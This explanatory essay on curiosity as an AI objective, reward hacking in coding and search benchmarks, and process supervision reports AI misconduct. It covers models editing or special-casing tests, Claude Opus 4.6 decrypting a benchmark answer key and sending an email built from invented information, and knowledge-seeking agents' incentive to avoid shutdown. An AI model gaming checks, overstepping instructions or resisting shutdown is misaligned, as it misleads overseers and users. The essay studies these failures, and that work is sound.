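An agent that asks a colleague can at least learn the truth, but a reward-seeking agent might prefer to fake its observations. Ring and Orseau examine this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent gives the box a program that changes what the agent observes. An agent that wants reward will set the box to show the maximum reward at every step, while one that wants to predict its observations correctly will set it to show something predictable.

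An agent that wants knowledge has no lasting use for the box. Suppose it programs the box to show a stain whatever the sediment contains. It will then see a stain whether the tool was dropped or it slipped, so seeing one leaves both probabilities at one half. The first time the agent uses the box, it may learn that it has such a box. After that, it is only reading back its own program and learns nothing about the trench.

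Ring and Orseau argue this informally, for an ideal agent with an earlier and simpler utility function. They add that the agent would still try to survive, because it can't go on learning if something rewrites its code. The protection covers only false observations that the agent knows it made. If the colleague lies and the agent trusts her completely, its entropy falls from one bit to zero and it becomes certain of something false. Information gain measures the change in the agent's own beliefs, so it leads to the truth only if the agent's hypotheses include the truth and it judges its sources correctly. Some hypotheses will also survive any evidence, such as Aslanides's example that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday.

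The simpler utility function had a worse problem, because it rewarded the agent for any observation the agent had considered improbable. This works in a deterministic world, where an observation can surprise the agent only if the agent was unsure which hypothesis was true. In a noisy world, an improbable observation can teach the agent nothing. The table compares expected information gain with the expected reward of what Aslanides calls an entropy-seeking agent, which scores $-\log_2 \xi(e)$ for each observation.

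| Action | Information gain (bits) | Reward for improbable observations (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the section | 1 | 1 |
| Ask a colleague who is always right | 1 | 1 |
| Ask a colleague who is right nine times in ten | 0.53 | 1 |
| Watch a screen that shows one of 256 pictures at random | 0 | 8 |
| Set the delusion box to show a stain | 0 | 0 |

An entropy-seeking agent would watch a screen showing noise indefinitely rather than do archaeology. Aslanides tested this in a 10-by-10 maze with a source of noise. The entropy-seeking agents stayed with the noise and stopped exploring, while an agent that maximised information gain explored normally.

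### A Sudoku contains nothing new

If information gain is supposed to capture the goal of solving things, it is odd that an ideal Bayesian reasoner gains no information by solving a Sudoku. Felgenhauer and Jarvis counted about $6.67 \times 10^{21}$ completed grids in 2005. An agent that thinks them all equally likely before it sees a puzzle has about 72.5 bits of uncertainty. The printed digits allow only one completion, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner loses all 72.5 bits when it reads them, before it starts solving the puzzle.

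This happens because ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. If the printed digits imply that the middle cell is 7, a coherent reasoner who is certain of the digits must also be certain of the 7. An ideal Bayesian scientist can therefore learn from experiments but not from proofs. A goal of gaining information would be pointless for most of mathematics and much of theoretical science.

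Garrabrant and colleagues offer a way out in *Logical Induction* (2016). They describe a procedure that a computer could in principle run, and that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The prices are good if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner of this kind can think that the middle cell is equally likely to be 4 or 7, even though the printed digits settle the matter. When it works out that the cell is 7, it gains one bit. (The guarantee concerns the long run, so its early probabilities for any single grid may be poor.)

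This gives the agent a reason to solve the Sudoku, but it would gain the same bit by turning to the solutions page. If it counts every bit of mathematics equally, it would also have a reason to calculate digits of pi forever, which would be silly. Each digit is worth $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, to a reasoner that can't predict it, and the digits never run out.

### Getting better at describing what one has seen

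Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity avoids this. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he considers an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Let $h_{t+1}$ be its history up to step $t+1$, and let $C(p, h)$ be the number of bits that a compression program $p$ needs to encode history $h$. The agent's reward for curiosity is the saving it makes when it improves the program:

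$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

Both terms use the same history, so the agent gets no reward just for collecting more observations. The digits of pi would give a large reward once, when the agent found a short program that generates them, and none after that.

Suppose the agent has stored 100 yes-or-no readings from the trench, which look random and so take up 100 bits. It then works out that a single winding burrow, which it can describe in 20 bits, accounts for all of them. Its reward is the 80 bits it saves. If the colleague describes the burrow instead, the agent can shorten its records in the same way and earn about as much (the exact figure depends on how one counts the storage of her message). But if she says only that the tool slipped, the agent may earn nothing, because it has to store one bit to save one. Compression progress thus requires more of the listener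 than information gain does, because the listener has to use what it is told to make sense of other things. This is close to what Hills means by understanding.

The Sudoku shows the same difference. Suppose a puzzle has 30 printed digits and 51 empty cells, and the agent doesn't know the rules. If it copies the solution, it has to store the 51 extra digits at about 3.2 bits each and makes no progress. If it learns to solve Sudokus, it can store only the printed digits and work out the rest, which saves about 162 bits minus the length of its solving method. The next puzzle brings no further progress because the agent already knows how to solve it, so the agent is rewarded for learning to solve Sudokus and not for each one it solves. It would also be rewarded for copying a solver program, since the formula has no term for who improved the compressor.

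Schmidhuber's theory concerns learners with limited abilities. Under either definition, a perfect reasoner has no reason to do Sudokus, because a perfect compressor would find the shortest encoding at once and never make progress, just as a logically omniscient reasoner learns nothing from a proof.

Random pictures bring no progress either, because each takes eight bits both before and after the agent studies it. Aslanides calls the entropy-seeking agent closely related to Schmidhuber's curiosity learning, but the two treat random pictures differently. Schmidhuber had tried rewarding a system for errors in its predictions, and in the early 1990s he addressed the problem of noise by rewarding improvement instead.

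Burda and colleagues (2018) ran into the problem again in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, when they trained neural-network agents to be curious by rewarding them whenever they failed to predict what would happen next. This worked surprisingly well in many video games, where unpredictable events often mean that the player has reached somewhere new. They then put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel at random. The agent learned to find its way through the maze far more slowly, because it could make new prediction errors by changing the channel. Researchers now call this the noisy TV problem. It is an unusually clear case of specification gaming, because the designers rewarded prediction errors as a stand-in for the discovery they wanted.

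### Would a curious AI keep us around?

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. When he started xAI in 2023, he said he would pause superintelligence development if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would want to keep humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. In February 2026, The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* quoted a video in which he made the same argument. He said that people are more interesting data points than gas, dust and asteroids, and that his "intuition suggests that maximally curious AI is the safest AI".

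Scott Alexander replied to the original plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He appreciates Musk's concern but thinks a maximally curious AI would be dangerous. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. An AI might lose interest in human flourishing once it had learned what there is to learn about it. It might also decide that dissecting some people and simulating the rest is a better way to study them than leaving society intact.

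The definitions above support Alexander. An agent that seeks information gain or compression progress values people for what it can still learn from them, so it values them less as it learns. Musk is right that a city offers a curious agent more than an asteroid does. But his argument works only if people are, and remain, more interesting than anything else the AI could do with the same planet. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly objects that happy, free people are not an efficient use of resources for producing truths.

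*maximal curiousity is not useful*, a forum post, raises a different difficulty, which is that one can value truth for itself or as a means to something else. If the AI wants truth as a means, its safety depends on what it wants the truth for, which Musk's proposal doesn't specify. One could defend a milder version of the plan, in which the AI is curious but also cares about people, though its safety would then depend mostly on the caring.

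Musk's more recent remarks put less weight on curiosity. In August 2026 he told the staff of Cursor, a coding company he had bought, that humanity will not be able to control AI, and that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, should therefore build technology that controls it automatically before its rivals do (Știrile ProTV, *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*). He also admitted that Grok was far behind its competitors. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, was unimpressed by his reason for wanting to build this technology first. Earlier in the year the blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, wrote that xAI's former safety team had left, and that Musk had responded that safety is everyone's job there. These are a critic's summaries, but they give little sign that the company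 is working out what "maximally curious" means.

### Explanation without a goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world without wanting anything. One part of it produces theories to explain the data, and another uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities instead of flat assertions. The system would help human researchers and check other AI systems' actions before those systems took them. In an interview quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio spoke of "pure knowledge machines".

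KL-KSA, a knowledge-seeking agent, chooses its actions in order to learn, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, by contrast, is supposed to have no goals, including curiosity. It is meant to explain whatever data it has and to have no preference about what happens next.

A team led by Bengio set out the theory in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The design depends on two choices, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a release from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system. First, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true". Second, training rewards it only for how well its hypotheses explain things, never for the consequences of its answers, a property the team calls consequence invariance.

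To see why consequence invariance matters, suppose a system predicts that archaeologists will go on believing the tool slipped down a burrow. They read the prediction, lose interest in the site and stop digging, so the prediction comes true. If training gave the system credit for this, it could learn to make predictions that bring themselves about. Under consequence invariance, the system gets no credit for influencing people, so training doesn't push it towards manipulating them. The team argues mathematically that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers. How reassuring this is depends on whether a real system would meet those conditions, which the argument can't establish.

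Scientist AI distinguishes claims from facts, so it would treat the verdict of the colleague in the trench as something to explain. She may have said the tool slipped because she saw the stain, or because she had read an old report and never looked. Explaining her testimony is better than just repeating it. But if the evidence shows that she is always right, the best explanation of what she said is that it's true, and the system learns the answer from her as readily as KL-KSA does.

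Some work under the proposal still needs an agent. LawZero assigns searching and tool use to separate code that people can audit, with a guardrail that withholds answers it classifies as too risky. The predictor doesn't search for anything, including a solver program. The system's design therefore determines which part uses the tools, without the system needing a goal of doing its own reasoning. This design also moves some of the safety problem into the code around the predictor.

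In September 2026 Canada committed C$150 million and Germany €100 million to Scientist AI, a model they are developing with LawZero, as TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported. The two governments hope to speed up scientific research and develop ways to supervise AI agents. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so the model will have to keep pace with the most capable agents.

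## What AI systems do when told to solve a task themselves

Most people who want an AI system to do its own reasoning write that requirement into the prompt, the text that tells a model what to do, rather than redesigning the system as LawZero proposes. Several groups have measured how often models follow such instructions, mostly on programming tasks, where a model can often pass an automatic check without doing the work.

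### Telling a model not to cheat

METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI models, described tests of OpenAI's o3 in its June 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one task, o3 had to make a script run faster. An early version of the model cheated in all 21 runs, for example by working out the result beforehand and storing it, so that the script only appeared fast. METR then added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often the first response contained a plan to cheat.

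| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Stick to the approach that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't "reward hack" (exploit flaws in the scoring) | 70% |
| The script will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

METR calls the effect of the instructions nearly negligible. Asking for the intended method clearly didn't help much, but with 20 runs per wording, the gap between 80% and 95% is only three runs, which isn't a good reason to think it made matters worse.

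However, o3 cheated most on this task. METR found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, another of its task collections. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the first collection because it could see the whole scoring program there, though the tasks may also have been harder.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found that wording can matter a great deal. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and changed the automatic tests to contradict the task's written description. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. They told the models to follow the description. A solution that does so cannot pass, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat. The tasks include 103 short, self-contained problems from one benchmark and 349 repairs to real software projects from the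 other, each in two versions.

On the short problems, the researchers compared four prompts, all of which forbade the model to modify the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either of the two loosest prompts. Also asking the model to pass all the tests made little difference. In the strictest prompt, the researchers asked the model to look for faulty tests and, if it found any, to stop and explain the fault instead of writing code to pass them. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%. On the software projects, a similar change only reduced it from 66% to 54%.

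Anthropic runs a comparable test on its own Claude models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports how often each model cheated on impossible tasks under two sets of instructions. Anthropic first gave the models minimal instructions. In the second version, it asked for a general solution, banned writing code to fit particular tests, and invited the models to say if the task was unreasonable.

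| Test | Model | Loose or minimal instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems, Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Software projects, Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Impossible tasks, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |

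The instructions that worked best described the awkward situation in advance and gave the model something acceptable to do. METR's instructions only named a standard of conduct. The models and tasks also differed, so this comparison is suggestive at most, but it fits another result from Zhong and colleagues. In their main experiments on software projects, models had to keep submitting solutions for a fixed number of turns, however often they failed. When they let a model end the session by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. So for the Sudoku, "deduce the grid, and if you get stuck, hand in what you have" is probably a better instruction than "deduce the grid and don't cheat".

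A model that is forbidden one shortcut can also switch to another. When Claude models cheated on the software projects, they mostly edited the tests, even though the prompt explicitly forbade it. GPT-5 and o3 often left the tests alone and wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or that made any comparison return equal. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

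### Misunderstanding the instruction or ignoring it

When an instruction fails, the designer needs to know whether the model misunderstood it or understood it and did something else. Clearer wording should fix a misunderstanding. If the model understood, the designer has to change the training or remove the shortcut.

METR has some direct evidence that o3 knowingly took unwanted shortcuts on some tasks and misunderstood others. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that fetched the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated. METR asked it ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

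o3's reasoning traces, the steps it writes before it responds, give some evidence that the model sometimes considers cheating while it works, rather than only recognising it when someone asks. OpenAI ran METR's automatic classifier over a sample of 2,752 past queries and shared the 15 traces that the classifier rated most suspicious. METR read them and confirmed that they contained reasoning about how to cheat, though a trace may not report the reasoning that produced the answer. METR also raises the possibility that models treat its tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. A model could then understand the rule but be wrong about whether it applied.

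The results for GPT-5 fit both explanations. On the short problems, better wording removed nearly all the cheating, as one would expect if the model had been unsure whether the description or the tests took priority. On the software projects, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time under the strict prompt, but letting it flag the task for a human cut the rate to 9%. A model might miss a contradiction between a test and the description in projects this large, but GPT-5 could use the flagging option sensibly only if it had noticed something wrong. It seems that in most of these cases it could recognise the conflict and still cheated when the session wouldn't end.

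Individual cases can be hard to classify even with the full record. Claude Opus 4.1 was told to stop a program from using some outdated settings, but the altered test required those settings to take priority. The model wrote code that gave them priority and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the model devised an excuse or misunderstood the task. Claude Opus 4, from the same family, was one of two models the researchers used to monitor for cheating. These monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on software projects, and they missed the backward-compatibility case.

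Anthropic reports a clearer failure to follow instructions in Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated ordinary software through the screen, it often worked around obstacles without asking, even when the system prompt (the standing instructions for a session) discouraged this. Earlier Claude models did not persist in this way. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the email from invented information and sent it. In other sessions, it was told to use only the graphical interface but worked around broken pages by other means.

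### Answers that a search turns up

Those experiments mostly concern tampering with a check. Looking up the answer differs because many AI systems now have web search and their designers want them to use it. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI studied what happens when the web contains the test. They gave three Perplexity search agents the questions from three benchmarks, then checked whether each agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark, with answers, from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

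On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, all three agents found copies of about 3.4% of the questions on Hugging Face. The rates were around 1% on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, a science benchmark. The agents did better on the Humanity's Last Exam questions they had found copies of, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore reran those questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Overall scores changed only modestly because so few questions were involved.

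In one log, an agent worked out its own answer to a question, compared it with the answer in the copied dataset, and submitted the dataset's answer. The agent reasoned, but the answer it submitted didn't come from its reasoning. It may not have disobeyed any instruction, though, because the researchers gave the agents the same prompts as models without web access, and there is no need to forbid those models from looking things up.

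Like hints, leaks vary in how much they reveal. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels. At the first and mildest, the search results include web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or the question's number. At the second, the agent finds material about the question that narrows its search, and at the third it finds the answer. The paper counts even the first level as contamination, although the agent hasn't opened the page yet, because its search is already directed at the test rather than the subject.

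OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that the model went further than following a stray search result on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers take persistent web browsing to find. It detected that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answer key. The encryption was meant to prevent what Han and colleagues had observed, but it doesn't protect the answers from an agent that recognizes what it has found and decodes it.

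Anthropic then improved its procedure for detecting cheating. In one configuration, the new procedure flagged 11 unintended solutions of various kinds. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, and the model got 8 right. The three wrong answers lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. So the shortcuts barely affected the score, and the model could probably have answered most of the 11 questions without them. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do has little to worry about here, but one who wants it to do its own research would count all 11 solutions as failures.

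She might also object to the other 1,255 questions. In this configuration, the main agent had no tools and could only start subagents, which did all the searching. Anthropic reports the result as Claude Opus 4.6's score, which is reasonable if the subagents count as part of the system.

Search agents can also depart from the intended method by recalling an answer instead of researching it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests whether they search for answers or just verify what they already know. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, three models answered many BrowseComp questions after only a few searches, apparently because they recalled an answer and confirmed it. Blocking websites would not have prevented this. On LiveBrowseComp, which uses time-sensitive questions, these quick solutions disappeared and the models searched for much longer.

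### Three measurements of one model

The BrowseComp score hardly changed when Anthropic excluded the shortcuts, but the treatment of shortcuts has a much larger effect on METR's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It then calculated the horizon in three ways, and the result varied more than twentyfold depending on how it treated the cheating.

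| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. In effect, this requires a model to do its own work, since it gets credit for a task only if it solves the task within the expected constraints. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks.

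None of the three treatments measures the model's ability. Counting cheating attempts as failures can fail a model on a task it could have done honestly, as would have happened with most of those 11 BrowseComp questions if Anthropic had not rerun them. Counting the attempts as successes treats the time horizon as an outcome goal and gives the model credit for exploiting bugs that real work might not contain. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours.

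METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR could in principle have repeated the spoiled runs with the bugs fixed, as Anthropic did with its leaks, but that would take time, and a model that cheats this readily may well find another bug.

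### Credit for discoveries

Outside a benchmark, there is usually no agreed rule about who must do the work, and people argue about it afterwards. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

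Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. That description is harsh, because by Bloom's account GPT-5 had found references, and the claim that it had solved the problems came from Weil. His colleague Mark Sellke had more carefully described the problems as "listed as open". A forgotten paper is as good as a new proof to a mathematician who only wants to know whether a problem has a solution. Finding ten of them is useful work, and would have been a success if Weil had described it that way.

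OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it claimed that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that the company published supporting remarks by several mathematicians with the announcement. They included Bloom, whose support carries some weight given his earlier objections.

A group of mathematicians set up the First Proof challenge to settle such questions in advance. *First Proof* (2026) presents ten research-level questions. The organisers had posted encrypted answers online and promised to release them later, so an AI system couldn't find their proofs in the literature. The challenge covers only the last stage of research, proving a statement that somebody has already formulated. It leaves out choosing the question and inventing the concepts, which the organisers consider just as essential to evaluate.

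Keeping the proofs secret doesn't stop a human from helping. In the first round, Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight problems, while the public solved three. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* suggests that the companies might have used better unreleased models, better supporting software, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google's team said there had been "absolutely no human intervention". Outsiders couldn't check this, so the organisers added requirements for the second round that were meant to verify such claims.

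The second round also has referees. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* describes how mathematicians read the solutions blind and rate each one on a four-point scale, from essentially flawless to rejected. Blind refereeing is a good way to judge a proof, but it can't show who came up with it, so the autonomy requirements have to address that separately. Puzzle federations similarly investigate suspicious scores instead of relying on the answer form. The autonomy requirements also don't settle which machines may help. Several groups in the first round used networks of language models that checked each other's work, which is autonomous if the contestant is the whole network but delegation if it is a single model.

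Credit is much harder to settle without rules set beforehand. Suppose a laboratory has spent years studying an enzyme and shares its findings with an AI model, which then proposes how the enzyme works. The model's developer says the model helped make the discovery, and the laboratory says it had already done most of the work. Both statements could be true, because "helped" could mean anything from supplying the decisive idea to writing a summary. A record of what the laboratory told the model, and when, would show which findings the model started from, but it would be harder to establish whether those findings amounted to a hint or to most of the solution.

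## Scoring the steps of the reasoning

The argument over the enzyme would be easier to settle if the model had recorded the steps it took from the laboratory's findings to its proposal. Many AI models write out steps like these before they answer, and a designer can score them during training. This seems a more direct way to encourage reasoning than scoring the answer. But it serves an own-reasoning goal only if the scores are accurate and the written steps are the ones that led to the answer.

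### Short steps that people can check

In 2022, Ought proposed supervising process and described a spectrum of machine-learning systems. At one end, designers train a whole system on its final results. At the other, they divide the task into pieces that people understand and supervise the work on each piece. The hard part is dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, which Ought calls factored cognition. People can then demonstrate each short task or give feedback on it. The system may even do the dividing, since that is also a task.

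Ought's review of the evidence on iron supplements divides naturally into small judgments. For each paper, the system answers a few narrow questions, such as whether the risk of bias is acceptably low, and discards the paper if it fails any. If no papers remain, the system relaxes the question and searches again. A supervisor can rate each judgment without knowing whether the final advice is right.

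Such a system delegates almost all of its work. One neural network might write the search queries, another pick out relevant passages and another summarise them, each trained separately on human examples. No single part does the whole literature review. That doesn't matter to Ought, which wants grounds for believing the answer, but a designer who wants the agent to do its own reasoning would have to count the whole system as the agent.

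Ought gives two arguments for working this way. The first is that the results of some tasks arrive too late, or never. Nobody can train a system to predict a policy's consequences over thirty years by waiting to see them, whereas data on what keeps people watching videos is easy to collect. Training on results will therefore make AI better at holding people's attention than at forecasting or government, unless somebody can break the long tasks into short ones. The second argument, about safety, is that a capable system will eventually game any measure of results. If people understand each component's role and have reasons to expect the component to fill it, they don't need to optimise the whole system for a score that it could game.

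Ought also worries that training on results will become the norm anyway. A system with sensible parts will nearly always do better on any one measure if all the parts are trained together on it, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced earlier structured ones. Ought imagines that a process-based system might resist such changes, because one component would have to propose them and another could reject them for making the system harder to understand. It concedes that this would protect only individual systems, and only if there is a fairly sharp line between components with a clear role and those without one.

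The worry looks well founded so far. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) write in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that training by reward has become increasingly important since DeepSeek-R1's success in 2025. DeepSeek-R1's developers relied largely on automatic checks of its final answers. Researchers who do supervise steps have mostly kept one large model that writes the whole solution and trained another to score what it writes.

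### How a process reward model works

A process reward model reads a problem and a partial solution and estimates whether the work so far is sound. Take a school problem. A box holds 12 pencils, and Anna buys three boxes and shares the pencils equally between herself and five friends. How many does each person get? The table shows a solution with a false second step and a correct final answer, along with three ways to label it. (The figures in the last column are invented.)

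| Step | Solution | Right final answer? | Steps correct so far? | Continuations from here that reach 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three boxes hold 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. | Yes | Yes | 9 in 10 |
| 2 | Anna and five friends make 5 people. | Yes | No | 7 in 10 |
| 3 | 36 ÷ 6 = 6. | Yes | No | 10 in 10 |
| 4 | Each person gets 6 pencils. | Yes | No | 10 in 10 |

Uesato and colleagues trained reward models on the first two kinds of label. For an outcome-supervised model, every step gets the label of the final answer, so the false step counts as correct. For a process-supervised model, the labels depend on where annotators find the first major mistake. In this example that is step 2, so the later steps also count as incorrect even though their sums are right.

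The method in the last column avoids the cost of human annotators. A computer stops the solution after each step, has the solver finish it many times from there, and counts how often the final answer is right. But as Fan and colleagues point out, a step may be wrong even if the solver can still reach the right answer from it. The solver in the table often recovers from its miscount of the friends, so step 2 still scores 7 in 10.

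None of these labels records that the solver recovered from an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) proposes a scorer that does, by treating each step as able to break or repair the reasoning so far. The scorer uses a few human step labels and many final-answer labels, and the paper reports consistent gains over earlier process reward models.

A reward model that has learned to predict the labels can choose among solutions. Suppose the solver writes five solutions to the pencil problem. Three of them divide by 5 and answer 7.2, and the reward model gives each a 0.2 probability of being sound. The other two answer 6. One is the solution in the table, which gets 0.1, and the other is correct throughout and gets 0.9. A majority vote picks 7.2. If the system instead adds up the probabilities of the solutions that reach each answer, 7.2 gets 0.6 and 6 gets 1.0.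 The system then returns the highest-rated solution that ends in 6, which is the sound one.

A designer can also use the reward model to train the solver. In one method that Uesato and colleagues tested, the solver proposes 96 versions of the next step, the system keeps the one with the highest score, and the solver continues from there. The solver then learns to imitate the solutions built this way. Choosing among alternatives one step at a time has an advantage over adding up the scores of all the steps, because an agent can raise the sum by padding its solution with true but useless statements.

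### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues compared training on steps with training on answers, using GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often the written solution contained a mistake. The table counts training on human-written solutions as process-based because the model learns to imitate the steps. "Scorer" means a reward model.

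| What the solver learned from | How the system chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome-supervised scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-supervised scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process-supervised scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
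| Human-written solutions, then the process-supervised scorer | Process-supervised scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers produced correct answers almost as often as training on the steps, and it needed only a few words of human input per problem instead of a full solution. But the steps were wrong much more often. One solver, asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and correctly answered 12.

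The figures for wrong steps are rough, since they come from 200 problems for each model and annotators often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both annotators found would lower the 3.8% in the last row to 0.5%, and counting those that either annotator found would raise it to 7.1%. The gap between 19.8% and 3.5% is still fairly convincing.

Surprisingly, outcome-supervised scorers had largely learned to judge steps. Their predictions matched the human labels for steps 85% of the time, but the outcome labels they had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than computing the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they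 are satisfied.

The following year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human step labels, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the earlier work, and used a harder set of problems called MATH. They had a solver generate up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and compared three ways of picking one. The process-supervised reward model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-supervised model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process-supervised model's advantage grew with the number of solutions.

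Step labels did improve the answers here, perhaps because the problems were harder or because there were many more labels. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) calls this a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method, and here the method OpenAI considered safer also performed better. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

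### Beyond mathematics

Scorers trained on human labels did not generalise very far, even within mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models usually fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than an ordinary language model prompted to criticise each step. Fan and colleagues report results on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or declare that there is none. A scorer trained on the OpenAI labels got 68.2 out of 100 on the school arithmetic but 44.3 on the hardest of the four problem sets.

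| Judge | Training for the task | Average ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels from OpenAI | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | None | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Outcome labels only | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

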